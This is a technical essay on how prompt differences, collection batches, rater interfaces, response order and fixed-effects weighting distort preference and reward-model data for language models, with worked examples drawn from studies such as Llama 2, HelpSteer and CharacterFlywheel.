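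At 1.7 billion parameters, using the correct means instead of omitting them raised the helpfulness of the kept responses by 0.118 points, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. Helpfulness improved with every seed and at both model sizes. However, the version that omitted the means ranked responses to the same prompt better, with a pair accuracy of 0.761 against 0.753, so choosing by pair accuracy alone would have selected the worse filter.

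Random selection would have given an average of 2.850, and selection by the human ratings themselves would have given 3.808. The correct-means version therefore achieved 52 percent of the possible improvement over random selection, and the omitted-means version achieved 39 percent. The omitted-means result shows that a model can learn something useful about differences between prompts without being trained on those differences.

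A second experiment used HelpSteer2 pairs and included ordinary Bradley-Terry training. At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct-means version kept responses that were 0.180 points more helpful than the Bradley-Terry version's. Their pair accuracies were 0.681 and 0.668, a difference small enough to be chance, so most of the advantage probably came from scoring responses more comparably across prompts.

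Annotator leniency may confound the HelpSteer results. Each response was rated by only one annotator, and the dataset does not identify the annotators. If lenient annotators tended to rate responses to certain kinds of prompt, their leniency would raise the average ratings of those prompts in both the training and test sets. The correct-means version would then score higher for predicting leniency.

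### Subtracting the prompt's average

If the offset had nothing to do with quality, removing it should improve selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with reference centring. They had two small language models write a total of twelve extra responses to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of these references from the score of every response in the pool. This kept the order within each prompt the same.

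On 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, centring lowered the average helpfulness of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for each of the six reward models in the main analysis. The drop was about 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, which served as AI judges.

The loss comes from the responses that change places:

change in average quality = share replaced × (quality of new responses − quality of old ones)

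For the model with the largest loss, a version of Skywork-Reward, centring replaced half of the kept responses. The replacements had an average rating of 2.65 and the responses they replaced 3.31, so the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33. Centring favours a response that stands out among bad ones over one that is typical among good ones. Across the six models, it removed between 29 and 102 of the 454 kept responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and added between 28 and 91 from the third with the worst.

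Subtracting only part of the reference average didn't help. When the researchers tested different fractions on half of the prompts, subtracting none of it worked best in almost every case.

Leniency among HelpSteer's annotators cannot explain all of this, because the loss also appeared without human ratings. On IFEval, where software checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of kept responses by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, again for all six models. On a set of news summaries, those kept after centring covered less of the important content for five of the six models, although the loss was clearly distinguishable from chance for only four.

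The prompt term can therefore reflect real differences in response quality, and a developer who removes it as a nuisance may discard good responses. It can also contain errors, as with the longer prompts above. In HelpSteer2's validation set, human ratings varied no more between prompts than expected by chance, but differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the six models' scores. Either the models' scores reflect differences in quality that do not exist, or the human ratings miss real ones. HelpSteer2's raters, who scored both responses to a prompt in turn, may have judged them partly against each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate the effect of this procedure from differences in the raters and responses.

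The choice also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. A developer who wants the best responses overall should keep the part of the offset that reflects quality. One who wants good coverage of every kind of prompt could select the best response to each prompt, because filtering the whole pool by score removes most responses to prompts that models answer badly.

Xiao and colleagues found that losing difficult prompts is sometimes an advantage. They had language models write several responses to each prompt, then trained the models on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. A version of Tulu 3 trained on the 30 percent of prompts with the highest average rewards won 38.9 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after adjusting for length, compared with 34.4 percent for a version trained on all the prompts. But when they trained a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,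 the most difficult quarter of prompts worked almost as well as an equal number of easier ones.

Better filtering also does not guarantee a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on data filtered with and without centring, and AI judges preferred neither. The judges often changed their answer when the order of the responses changed, so the test could have missed a real difference.

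### Comparing responses to different prompts

A developer who wants comparable scores needs labels that contain information about differences between prompts, such as ratings or users' reactions. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages into levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit approval. They then trained a reward model to predict the level for each of 186,000 responses, without pairing responses.

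As with ratings, the reward model learns the level as well as the gaps, along with anything else that affects users' satisfaction. For example, users often complained when a model rightly refused a harmful request. After Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, the smaller of their two models preferred the refusal in 90.4 percent of test cases where refusing was right, up from 28.5 percent. In cases where it should have preferred a helpful answer, its accuracy fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent. Training on satisfaction gave the larger model no clear advantage when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it on HelpSteer. The responses it kept had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for their six main reward models.

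A third source is comparisons between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues favour these because the gaps in quality are larger and so easier to judge. They prove that cross-prompt labels are, on average, at least as accurate as same-prompt labels if response quality follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt, and if accuracy rises with the quality gap at a diminishing rate.

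Suppose the quality of responses to each prompt is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the averages of different prompts are also normally distributed with a variance of 1. The difference in quality between two responses then has a variance of 2 if they answer the same prompt and 4 if they answer different ones. With β = 1, Sun and colleagues' figures imply that raters label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly and 72.5 percent of cross-prompt pairs.

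Raters comparing responses to different prompts may reward the easier prompt. In this example, half of the variance in the cross-prompt gap comes from the prompts. Even a rater who never made a mistake would pick the response that was better relative to its own prompt's average only 75 percent of the time, compared with every time for same-prompt pairs.

Sun and colleagues' experiments partly answer the objection. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons and used each one to choose the best of 500 responses to the same prompt, so no response could score higher because its prompt was easier. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons chose better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons, across six language models and both the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF.

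The benefit of cross-prompt training depended on how similar the same-prompt responses were. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often produced reward models that were hardly useful, and cross-prompt training helped a lot. When they paired the best response with the worst, the benefit shrank, though cross-prompt training did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit.

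However, the labels came from an existing reward model, not from people. The researchers treated its scores as the true measure of quality and added simulated errors, which became rarer as the gap between the two responses' scores grew. The model can score a poem and a piece of tax advice on the same scale, but a human rater may have no clear idea which is better, or may simply prefer poems. The experiments show that cross-prompt comparisons help if raters can make them consistently, but did not test whether people can.

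*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) studies how to choose the most informative pairs to label. For a simple reward model, the information in a comparison depends on the product of the squared difference between the responses' features and p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two responses have equal rewards, about 0.20 when their rewards differ by 1, and 0.02 when they differ by 4. A pair with a very large reward gap therefore gets a reliable label, but the model learns almost nothing from it.

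Shen and colleagues found that allowing cross-prompt comparisons made labelling considerably more efficient. Their formula suggests a different reason from the earlier paper's. Responses to different prompts vary more in their features, so a comparison can be informative even when the gap in quality is moderate. Data collectors who want this variety could limit the advantage of easy prompts by pairing responses to similar questions, which should have similar offsets. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier method, RPO, that compares responses to both identical and similar questions, although it trains the language model directly instead of building a reward model.

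### When the prompt changes the ranking

Many prompts also change which responses are better, as in the earlier example of conciseness from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. This can happen even when the prompts have the same offset. Suppose the ideal length is 100 words for a summary and 500 words for a story, with the same squared penalty as before, measured in hundreds of words:

| | 200 words | 400 words | Average |
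|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | −1 | −9 | −5 |
| Story | −9 | −1 | −5 |

The two prompts have the same average, so there is no difference in offset to subtract. Yet the shorter response wins by 8 points as a summary and loses by 8 as a story. Writing z for the length and g for the ideal shows why:

−(z − g)² = −z² + 2gz − g²

The term g² depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two responses to that prompt. The term 2gz does not cancel, because it multiplies a property of the prompt by a property of the response. Neither a constant for each prompt nor reference centring can remove 2gz, and it should not be removed, because it reflects what the user asked for.

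A reward model that ignored the prompt would average over the two tasks. If four-fifths of the training pairs were summaries and the rest were stories, it would learn that short responses are better and would then choose stories that are too short. To learn that the better length depends on the task, a reward model needs training data with both short and long responses for each task.

Reward models react strongly to the combination of prompt and response. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under randomly chosen wrong prompts, the average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations for the six main models. Whether a response was paired with its own prompt accounted for 4 to 18 times as much of the variation in scores as which response it was. This is an extreme test, since a response to the wrong prompt is usually useless.

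*RMGAP* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model receives four responses in different styles and writes a realistic prompt to suit each one, without naming the style. The four responses stay the same across prompts, but each should score highest under the prompt written for it. Prompt offsets could not produce this pattern, because an offset shifts every response's score under a prompt by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

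## Collection batches, recruitment waves and interface changes

The mix of prompts is one of several things that can change when a developer collects a new batch. The others are the raters, the instructions, the interface, the model that writes the responses, and the date. Some of their effects cancel when one rater compares two responses in the same batch, but others remain:

| Part of the batch | Example of a change | What can remain in a comparison |
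|---|---|---|
| Raters | A second recruitment wave | The new raters' tastes |
| Instructions | A rule against padding | The weight that raters give to length |
| Interface | Four responses on the screen instead of two | Preference for a position, tie threshold |
| Prompts | More coding questions | Which features make a response better |
| Response-generating model | A newer version | The size of the gaps between responses |
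| Date | A change in public opinion | Changes in taste |

The list includes the date because people's views can change even when the task stays the same. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that reward models usually assume fixed preferences.

If all of these effects are additive, a batch's constant is their sum:

batch term = raters + instructions + interface + prompts + response model + date

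Suppose the average rating rises by 1 point between two batches. Better responses may have added 0.8 points and a new slider 0.5, while stricter recruits took away 0.3. Or the slider may have added the whole point, with no improvement in the responses. A fixed effect for each batch removes 1 point either way. This is enough to compare responses within a batch, but the developer can't use it to judge whether the new model is better, because it also removes any improvement. As with raters and batches, separating the effects of two changes requires some labels collected with one change but not the other.

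The parts tend to change together for practical reasons. A larger order of labels requires more raters, and a new product feature may require a new screen. One change can also cause another. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When one version overused emojis, the team responded by adjusting both the annotation guidelines and the data mix for later versions.

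### Near-ties in Llama 2's batches

Meta had already collected preference data on a large scale for the chat version of Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The first and last batches differed in several ways, including length in tokens, or word fragments:

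| | Batch 1 | Batch 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,561 | 249,356 |
| Average turns per conversation | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Average tokens per response | 159 | 259 |
| Average tokens per example | 547 | 1,008 |

The batches grew because Meta added annotators and annotators became faster with practice. The team also asked annotators to begin with fairly simple prompts and move towards complex ones, and it kept updating the models that wrote the responses. Touvron and colleagues link the longer examples to a deliberate increase in multi-turn conversations. But the average number of turns fell from 4.4 to 3.6 by the eighth batch before recovering, while responses became 63 percent longer. Longer responses must therefore explain much of the increase.

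Over the 14 batches, the share of choices marked "negligibly better" rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improving models, since two good responses are hard to tell apart. Better models can produce this kind of shift even if raters' standards stay the same. If the quality gaps between paired responses follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2, and raters call any gap smaller than 0.5 negligible, about 20 percent of pairs are near-ties. If better models halve the standard deviation to 1, the share rises to 38 percent.

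The share of near-ties would also rise to 38 percent if the gaps stayed the same and raters doubled their threshold from 0.5 to 1, because it depends only on the ratio of the two. An increase in near-ties therefore doesn't show whether raters have changed. Harder prompts could also increase near-ties by making real differences difficult to see. Touvron and colleagues infer from a fall in reward-model scores that the prompts became harder. The fall is weak evidence, because Nie and colleagues found that such scores often reflect length and the number of turns instead of difficulty.

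An increase in near-ties also makes a reward model look worse. On its own test set, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7 percent of the choices labeled "significantly better", 67.5 percent of those labeled "better", 60.9 percent of those labeled "slightly better" and 54.7 percent of those labeled "negligibly better". Suppose these four categories make up 30, 30, 25 and 15 percent of an early batch, and 10, 25, 35 and 30 percent of a late one. Average accuracy would fall from 67.9 to 62.7 percent, and a developer might wrongly blame the new recruits.

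### Accuracy on later batches in CharacterFlywheel

Nie and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicts labels from batches collected after its training data. They used four batches, dated from September to December 2024, and trained each new reward model on all the batches available so far. In the "static" part of the data, annotators read an existing conversation and judged the final responses. The table shows the percentage of these pairs that each reward model predicted correctly:

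| Latest batch in training | September test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A reward model scored between 55.5 and 61.9 percent on batches collected after its training data, which Nie and colleagues round to 55 to 60 percent. Including a batch in training raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 percentage points over the previous model. Accuracy on later batches was only 50.0 to 54.6 percent (chance is 50 percent) in the "interactive" part, where annotators chatted with the character themselves and judged each turn.

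Random errors in the December labels can't explain the jump from 61.9 to 74.2 percent, because both reward models faced the same labels. The larger amount of training data is also an unlikely explanation. Adding the October batch did nothing for accuracy on November or December, and three additional batches raised accuracy on September by less than 2 points. The December batch must therefore have contained something that predicted December's labels and was mostly absent from earlier batches. There are several candidates:

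- **Responses.** Developers drew them from a changing pool of models, and wrote some with special rewriting prompts. The reward model may have needed examples of the new kinds of response.
- **Conversations.** They came from internal testers and from users, whose interests change. Meta also added features such as image generation after the launch.
- **Raters.** A different group of annotators may have had different tastes.
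- **Instructions.** The specific questions to annotators evolved over the project, although Nie and colleagues say that they kept the guidelines largely constant.
- **Filters.** The team removed pairs that differed too much in features such as length or number of emojis, so a change in the filter would change which pairs remained.
- **Shared sources in training and test data.** If test pairs came from the same annotators or conversations as training pairs, the reward model could benefit from details that would be useless elsewhere.

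In the first two cases the reward model learns something useful about new responses and conversations, while in the last it learns where the labels came from. The accuracy figures fit any mixture of these cases. Meta could have narrowed them down by having December's annotators relabel November's pairs, using December's instructions and interface. If the November reward model predicted the new labels about as well as the original ones, the difference between the batches would come mainly from the conversations and responses. If its accuracy fell towards 62 percent, that would suggest the difference came from the raters, the instructions or the interface.

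Nie and colleagues consider the batches compatible because training on new batches barely reduced accuracy on old ones, and they attribute this to the stable guidelines. The final reward model predicted all four batches well, which would be difficult if raters had applied opposite standards to similar responses. But if each batch's responses had a recognisable style, the model could also have learned a separate standard for each batch.

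Differences in annotator agreement can make one batch look easier to predict than another. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair predicted 60.2 percent of randomly chosen test labels, but 71.0 percent of unanimous ones. Switching from single labels to unanimous ones between batches could therefore look like a large improvement in the reward model.

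Two sources of data from the same period can also give different results for the same model. The reward-model win rate of the chatbot's twelfth version over the previous one was 70.7 percent on user traffic but 43.7 percent on internal traffic. In a live test, engagement depth (how much active users engage) fell by 2.9 percent. The team concluded that it had overfitted the chatbot to a reward model trained on user traffic and began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

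### Experiments that change only the interface

An experiment can isolate one part of a batch by changing only that part. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 US annotators to five layouts of the same task, marking 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All annotators received the same definitions, and three people judged each tweet in each layout.

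| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The layout alone changed the share of tweets labeled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share labeled hate speech by up to 6.7. When annotators answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other, each question got fewer positive answers if it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second set of answers.

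They then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. The classifiers differed in accuracy and in their predictions, but none did better on labels from its own layout than on labels from the others. In CharacterFlywheel, by contrast, including a batch in training changed accuracy on that batch a lot. This is a reason to doubt that small interface changes caused most of that change, but it is a weak one because classifying tweets is a different task from comparing a chatbot's replies.

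Raters in a batch can agree closely and still give different labels under another interface. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) separately measures whether language models acting as annotators repeat their labels when only the run changes and whether they keep them when the task design changes. The distinction also applies to human raters, who may agree because a badly placed button affects them all in the same way.

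#### Wording and training

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether a data collector can change the standard people apply. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then compared two paths of a vehicle on a grid. A path can be judged by the points the vehicle collects along it or by regret, which measures how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. A path that picks up a coin but heads away from a large prize does well on points and badly on regret.

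Showing people each path's points or its regret moved their choices towards the standard shown, although nobody told them to use it. The two groups had 39 and 43 people, and a control group had 42. Training people to apply one of the standards also moved their choices towards it, with 10 people in each group. When people trained on one game and then judged another, the effect persisted for points but not for regret, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think was too tiring to calculate.

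Changing the question had a weaker effect. With nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path they preferred produced a small but statistically significant shift towards points. Asking which path showed "better decision-making" produced no clear shift towards regret, and it again had no significant effect in another version of the game, where tunnels moved the vehicle at random. A new question, about which path people would prefer to start with, produced a significant shift towards regret but no significant shift towards the standard it was meant to encourage.

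New instructions of this kind change what a whole batch of raters prefers, so their effect does not cancel in preference pairs. The size of the effect for text is unclear, since these experiments used small groups and simple games. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that their standards mostly coincide when people judge a single response, and expect the method to matter more for longer interactions.

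#### Ratings and direct choices

Switching from ratings to direct choices is another change of interface. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option but rate another higher, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that similar reversals could affect preference data. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives examples with responses from language models. In one, annotators who ranked two responses favoured the denser one and found the other dull, but the ratings did not favour the denser one. Annotators who compared responses also tended to write longer explanations, with more about how the responses differed.

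In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each response in a pair and then say which they preferred and how strongly. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5 percent still had a consistent winner, so direct choices picked up differences that a five-point scale missed. The correlation may be higher than it would be if separate groups had given the ratings and the preferences, because these annotators gave both in one sitting and had just seen their own ratings.

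The two formats produced similar reward models. On RewardBench, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 percent. Models trained on the preferences scored 91.5 percent with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and 92.7 percent with a version that gave strong preferences more weight. This suggests that ratings and preferences can work about equally well when the responses are the same and the quality checks are strict, but it does not show that a developer can safely switch between them partway through a dataset.

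### The order of responses on the screen

When raters compare two responses, they seem to favor the second slightly. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent, and had no overall preference in the rest. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills in language models, reports 43.63 percent for option B and 39.23 percent for option A. Excluding ties, the second response won about 53 percent of the time in both datasets. If the responses were otherwise evenly matched, this corresponds to an advantage of only about 0.1 on the reward model's scale.

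Wang and colleagues could not tell whether their annotators favoured the second position or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. In separate helpfulness ratings, annotators also scored the second response higher more often than the first (39.3 percent against 33.9 percent). The preference question therefore did not create the imbalance, but annotators may have rated the responses in the order they saw them.

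Showing the same pair in both orders resolves this ambiguity. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated 10 percent of its comparisons with the options swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same in over 90 percent of cases on average, so position and ordinary inconsistency together had at most a modest effect. *Copilot Arena* (2025) handles the problem by randomising which of two code suggestions appears on top. The order could easily matter there because a programmer accepts the top suggestion with one key and the bottom one with two.

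The number of options can change the direction of position bias. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019), crowdworkers chose the best answer to questions about English, with the answers in random order. They favoured the last answer when they saw two, but answers near the top when they saw eight. A position correction estimated from batches with two responses may therefore be wrong, and even have the wrong sign, for batches with more.

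### Correcting ratings with anchor items

An anchor item is a prompt and response that raters judge in more than one batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks, of which anchor items are one form, to guard against drift in annotators' labels. Because the text stays the same, any change in its average rating beyond chance must come from the raters, the instructions, the interface or the date.

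Suppose a developer introduces a new interface and keeps the same raters and instructions. The average ratings change as follows:

| | Old interface | New interface | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 6.0 | 6.6 | +0.6 |
| All items | 6.2 | 7.4 | +1.2 |

The anchor items suggest that the interface added 0.6 points. Subtracting this from the change in all items leaves the part due to other changes, such as better responses or easier prompts:

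(7.4 − 6.2) − (6.6 − 6.0) = 0.6

The correction assumes that the new interface raises ratings of the other items by as much as it raises ratings of the anchor items. It also assumes that nothing else changed how raters judged the anchors. If the developer had recruited new raters at the same time, the first 0.6 would combine their leniency with the effect of the interface. The second 0.6 would still measure the change in prompts and responses, as long as the new raters and interface affected all items equally.

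The first assumption fails if the interface changes how raters use the scale. Suppose it stretches all ratings away from 5 by a factor of 1.6. The anchors still go from 6.0 to 6.6, because 5 + 1.6 × 1.0 = 6.6. But the new items, which average 7.4, would have averaged 6.5 on the old interface, because 5 + 1.6 × 1.5 = 7.4. The other changes therefore added only 0.3 points on the old scale (6.5 − 6.2), half the corrected estimate.

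Anchors of varied quality can show whether a new interface adds a constant to every rating or stretches the scale. If it adds 0.6, anchors that averaged 3 and 7 will move to 3.6 and 7.6. If it stretches the scale around 5, they might move to 1.8 and 8.2.

The correction can also be imprecise. If single ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1.5, and 100 anchors each get one independent rating before and one after, the standard error of the change is about 0.21. The 95 percent interval for the interface effect runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. Using 400 anchors would halve its width. Raters who remember an anchor may also repeat their earlier score, which would hide part of the change.

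Preference data need anchor pairs instead of single items, because a constant shift in ratings cancels in a comparison. For Llama 2, later raters could have judged a sample of early pairs again. If the share of near-ties on those pairs had stayed stable, that would have supported the explanation that the models had improved, while a rise would have suggested that the raters or their instructions had changed.

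Anchor pairs can also show a change in raters' taste. If the longer response in a set of pairs wins 60 percent of the time before a new instruction and 45 percent after it, its advantage on the reward model's scale has fallen by about 0.6. The developer can't subtract 0.6 from every pair, because the instruction should matter less when two responses have similar lengths. To estimate the new weight on length, the developer needs anchor pairs with different gaps in length.

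### Randomised launches and before-and-after comparisons

If the developer can still use the old interface, the most reliable method is to run both for a while and randomly assign tasks to each. In the example above, new items would average 7.4 on the new interface. They would average 6.8 on the old one if the new interface adds a constant, and 6.5 if it stretches the scale. The developer can therefore measure the interface's effect on the new items directly, without assuming it is the same as the effect on the anchors.

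Randomly assigning each of a rater's tasks to one of the two interfaces removes differences in leniency between raters from the comparison, but habits from one interface may carry over to the other. Assigning each rater to a single interface, as Kern and colleagues did, avoids this but requires more raters. Neither design helps after the interface has changed, unless the old one still exists. If it doesn't, anchor items can still help, because raters can judge old items again.

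A developer with neither anchors nor a randomised launch can compare labels from just before and just after the change. This assumes that nothing else changed at the same time and that any gradual trend is too slow to matter. If ratings drift upwards by 0.1 points a week for other reasons, comparing the four weeks before a launch with the four weeks after it overstates the interface's effect by 0.4 points. Comparing one week on each side reduces the error to 0.1 points but uses only a quarter of the labels. A short window doesn't help if the new interface launches at the same time as a new model or new instructions.

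Burghardt and colleagues studied an interface change on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. In August 2009, the site stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. Before the change, an older answer could have won votes because of its quality or because it came first. They compared votes on tied pairs of answers before and after the change, grouped by the number of answers on the page. The older answer was up to 30 percent more likely to win a vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random.

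This understates the difference between the two positions, because random order still puts the older answer first half the time. On pages with 15 answers, the older answer's chance of winning was about 45 percent when it always came first and 35 percent in random order, which implies about 25 percent when it came second.

The conclusions were the same when the data were restricted to six months on each side of the change, so slow changes in the site's users are unlikely to explain them. An earlier study of the same event pooled all the votes and found no significant effect of position. Pooling probably hid the effect, because most questions had few answers and the advantage of coming first grew with the number of answers.

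## What within-group comparison costs

Grouping the Stack Exchange votes by the number of answers on the page revealed an effect that pooling had hidden. But finer grouping doesn't always help. A within-group comparison uses only the differences inside each group, so it ignores every group whose responses don't differ, and it can change whose preferences the result describes.

### Groups with nothing to compare

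Suppose Cara rated 50 detailed responses and no terse ones. With detailed responses coded as 1, her average code is 1. Subtracting that average from each code leaves 50 zeros, so her ratings contribute nothing to the estimated effect of detail.

Within-group comparison can remove most of a dataset. *Selection into Identification in Fixed Effects Models, with Application to Head Start* (Miller, Shenhav and Grosz, 2023) re-examined studies of Head Start, a US preschool programme for poor children. These studies compare siblings, so their estimates depend only on families in which one child attended and another did not. Of 5,355 children with siblings, 1,098 lived in such families. The comparison dropped 93 percent of the white children and 62 percent of the black children. It also over-represented large families, which are more likely to include both a child who attended and one who did not.

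Preference data from the public have even smaller groups. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes votes from a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. The dataset contains 33,000 conversations from more than 13,000 users, or about 2.5 each. The 20 models form 190 possible pairs, and a typical user has voted on only two or three of them, too few to rank the models.

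Exact matching on user, prompt and batch usually leaves a single vote in each cell. The user's leniency doesn't affect that vote, but one vote isn't enough to tell whether taste has distorted a comparison between kinds of prompt. That requires votes from the same user on both kinds. If a fifth of all conversations were about code and users picked their topics at random, 32 percent of users with two conversations would have one about code and one about something else, and 48 percent of users with three would have both kinds. Real users probably return to the same topics, which would lower these shares.

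Comparing within raters loses less information when a dataset has fewer raters who each make more comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report that the median PRISM participant held 6 conversations and made 19 comparisons, while the median Community Alignment annotator held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons.

More labels per rater don't help if the responses in a set are all alike. Zhang and colleagues had language models write sets of four responses to everyday prompts, and used GPT-4o to classify the values in them. On average, only 15 percent of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, and only 30 percent contained one that leaned towards economic and physical security. A set without such a response can't show how much anyone wants one, however many people judge it.

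### Which raters count most

Among raters who have judged both kinds of response, some count more than others. Suppose Ana and Ben each give 100 ratings, and this time they differ in taste. Half of Ana's responses are detailed, and detail is worth +1 to her. Only a tenth of Ben's are detailed, and detail is worth −1 to him. In a linear model with a constant for each rater, a rater's weight is n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of ratings and p is the share of detailed responses:

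| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed responses | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Effect of detail | +1 | −1 |
| Weight | 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 |

estimate = (25 × 1 + 9 × (−1)) / (25 + 9) = 16 / 34 = 0.47

The unweighted average of the two effects is 0. An analyst who reported 0.47 as the effect on a typical rater would conclude that people like detail, when one rater likes it and the other dislikes it just as much.

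The weights come from the within-stratum slope, whose denominator is the sum of the squared centred codes. For Ana this sum is 100 × 0.5² = 25, and for Ben it is 10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1² = 9. These sums also measure precision, because if single ratings have noise variance σ², the difference between Ana's two averages has variance σ²/25 and Ben's has variance σ²/9. Weighting by precision is best if detail has the same effect on everyone, because both raters' differences then estimate the same number.

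Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, argue that the weights result from a misspecified model, which has one coefficient for an effect that varies. They recommend changing the model instead of diagnosing the weights. An analyst can fit a separate effect of detail for each rater and then average the effects, which here gives (1 − 1) / 2 = 0.

Hazlett and Shinkre also describe reweighting the ratings so that both kinds of response have the same mix of raters. Ben's 10 ratings of detailed responses would each count five times, to match Ana's 50, and Ana's 50 ratings of terse responses would each count 1.8 times, to match Ben's 90. This also gives an estimate of 0. With a noise standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error rises from 0.26 to 0.29 under either method. Hazlett and Shinkre expect the loss of precision to be small when the model has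 few variables relative to the sample, but a dataset with thousands of raters does not meet that condition.

The analyst still has to choose which average to report. If 80 percent of a product's users resemble Ben, the relevant effect is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

It is unclear how often this weighting matters in practice. *Broken or Fixed Effects?*, by Gibbons, Suárez Serrato and Urbancic, replicated eight influential economics papers. Effects varied significantly between groups in seven, and in six the average effect differed from the fixed-effects estimate by a statistically or economically significant amount. Miller and colleagues interpret the same results as showing a bias of less than 5 percent for most estimates. In their own data, losing the families without variation distorted the estimate more than weighting the remaining families unequally.

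Changing the weights among the remaining groups can't repair that loss, because the data contain no estimate for the groups that dropped out. Miller and colleagues therefore let the remaining families stand in for similar missing families. They weight each family's estimate by the probability that such a family belongs to the population of interest, divided by the probability that it includes both a child who attended Head Start and one who didn't. Among white participants, the estimated increase in college attendance from Head Start was 12 percentage points in the sibling comparison and 2.1 points (standard error 5.9) after reweighting.

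The same method works for raters. Suppose half of all raters are regulars and half are occasional. Detail raises scores by 0.2 points among regulars and by 1 point among occasional raters. If 80 percent of regulars but only 20 percent of occasional raters have judged both kinds of response, regulars make up four-fifths of the raters who have judged both. The average effect among those raters is 0.36, compared with 0.6 among all raters. Dividing the regulars' weights by 0.8 and the occasional raters' weights by 0.2 restores the 0.6. This works only if the occasional raters who judged both kinds have the same tastes as those who did not.

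So a gap between a pooled estimate and a within-rater estimate isn't always confounding. The within-rater estimate also describes different people.

#### Constants for raters and batches together

With separate constants for raters and batches, some weights can be negative. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, show that the estimate can then be negative even though every individual effect is positive. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate terse responses at 5 in every batch. Detail is worth 1 point to Ana in batch 2, 4 points to her in batch 3, and 1 point to Ben in batch 3:

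| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Terse, 5 | Detailed, 6 | Detailed, 9 |
| Ben | Terse, 5 | Terse, 5 | Detailed, 6 |

Least squares with a constant for each rater and each batch gives an effect of −0.5, the average of two comparisons. From batch 1 to batch 2, Ana switches to rating detailed responses and Ben doesn't, which gives (6 − 5) − (5 − 5) = +1. From batch 2 to batch 3, Ben switches while Ana rates detailed responses in both, which gives (6 − 5) − (9 − 6) = −2. The second comparison subtracts Ana's growing taste for detail from the change in Ben's ratings, as if it were a difference between the batches.

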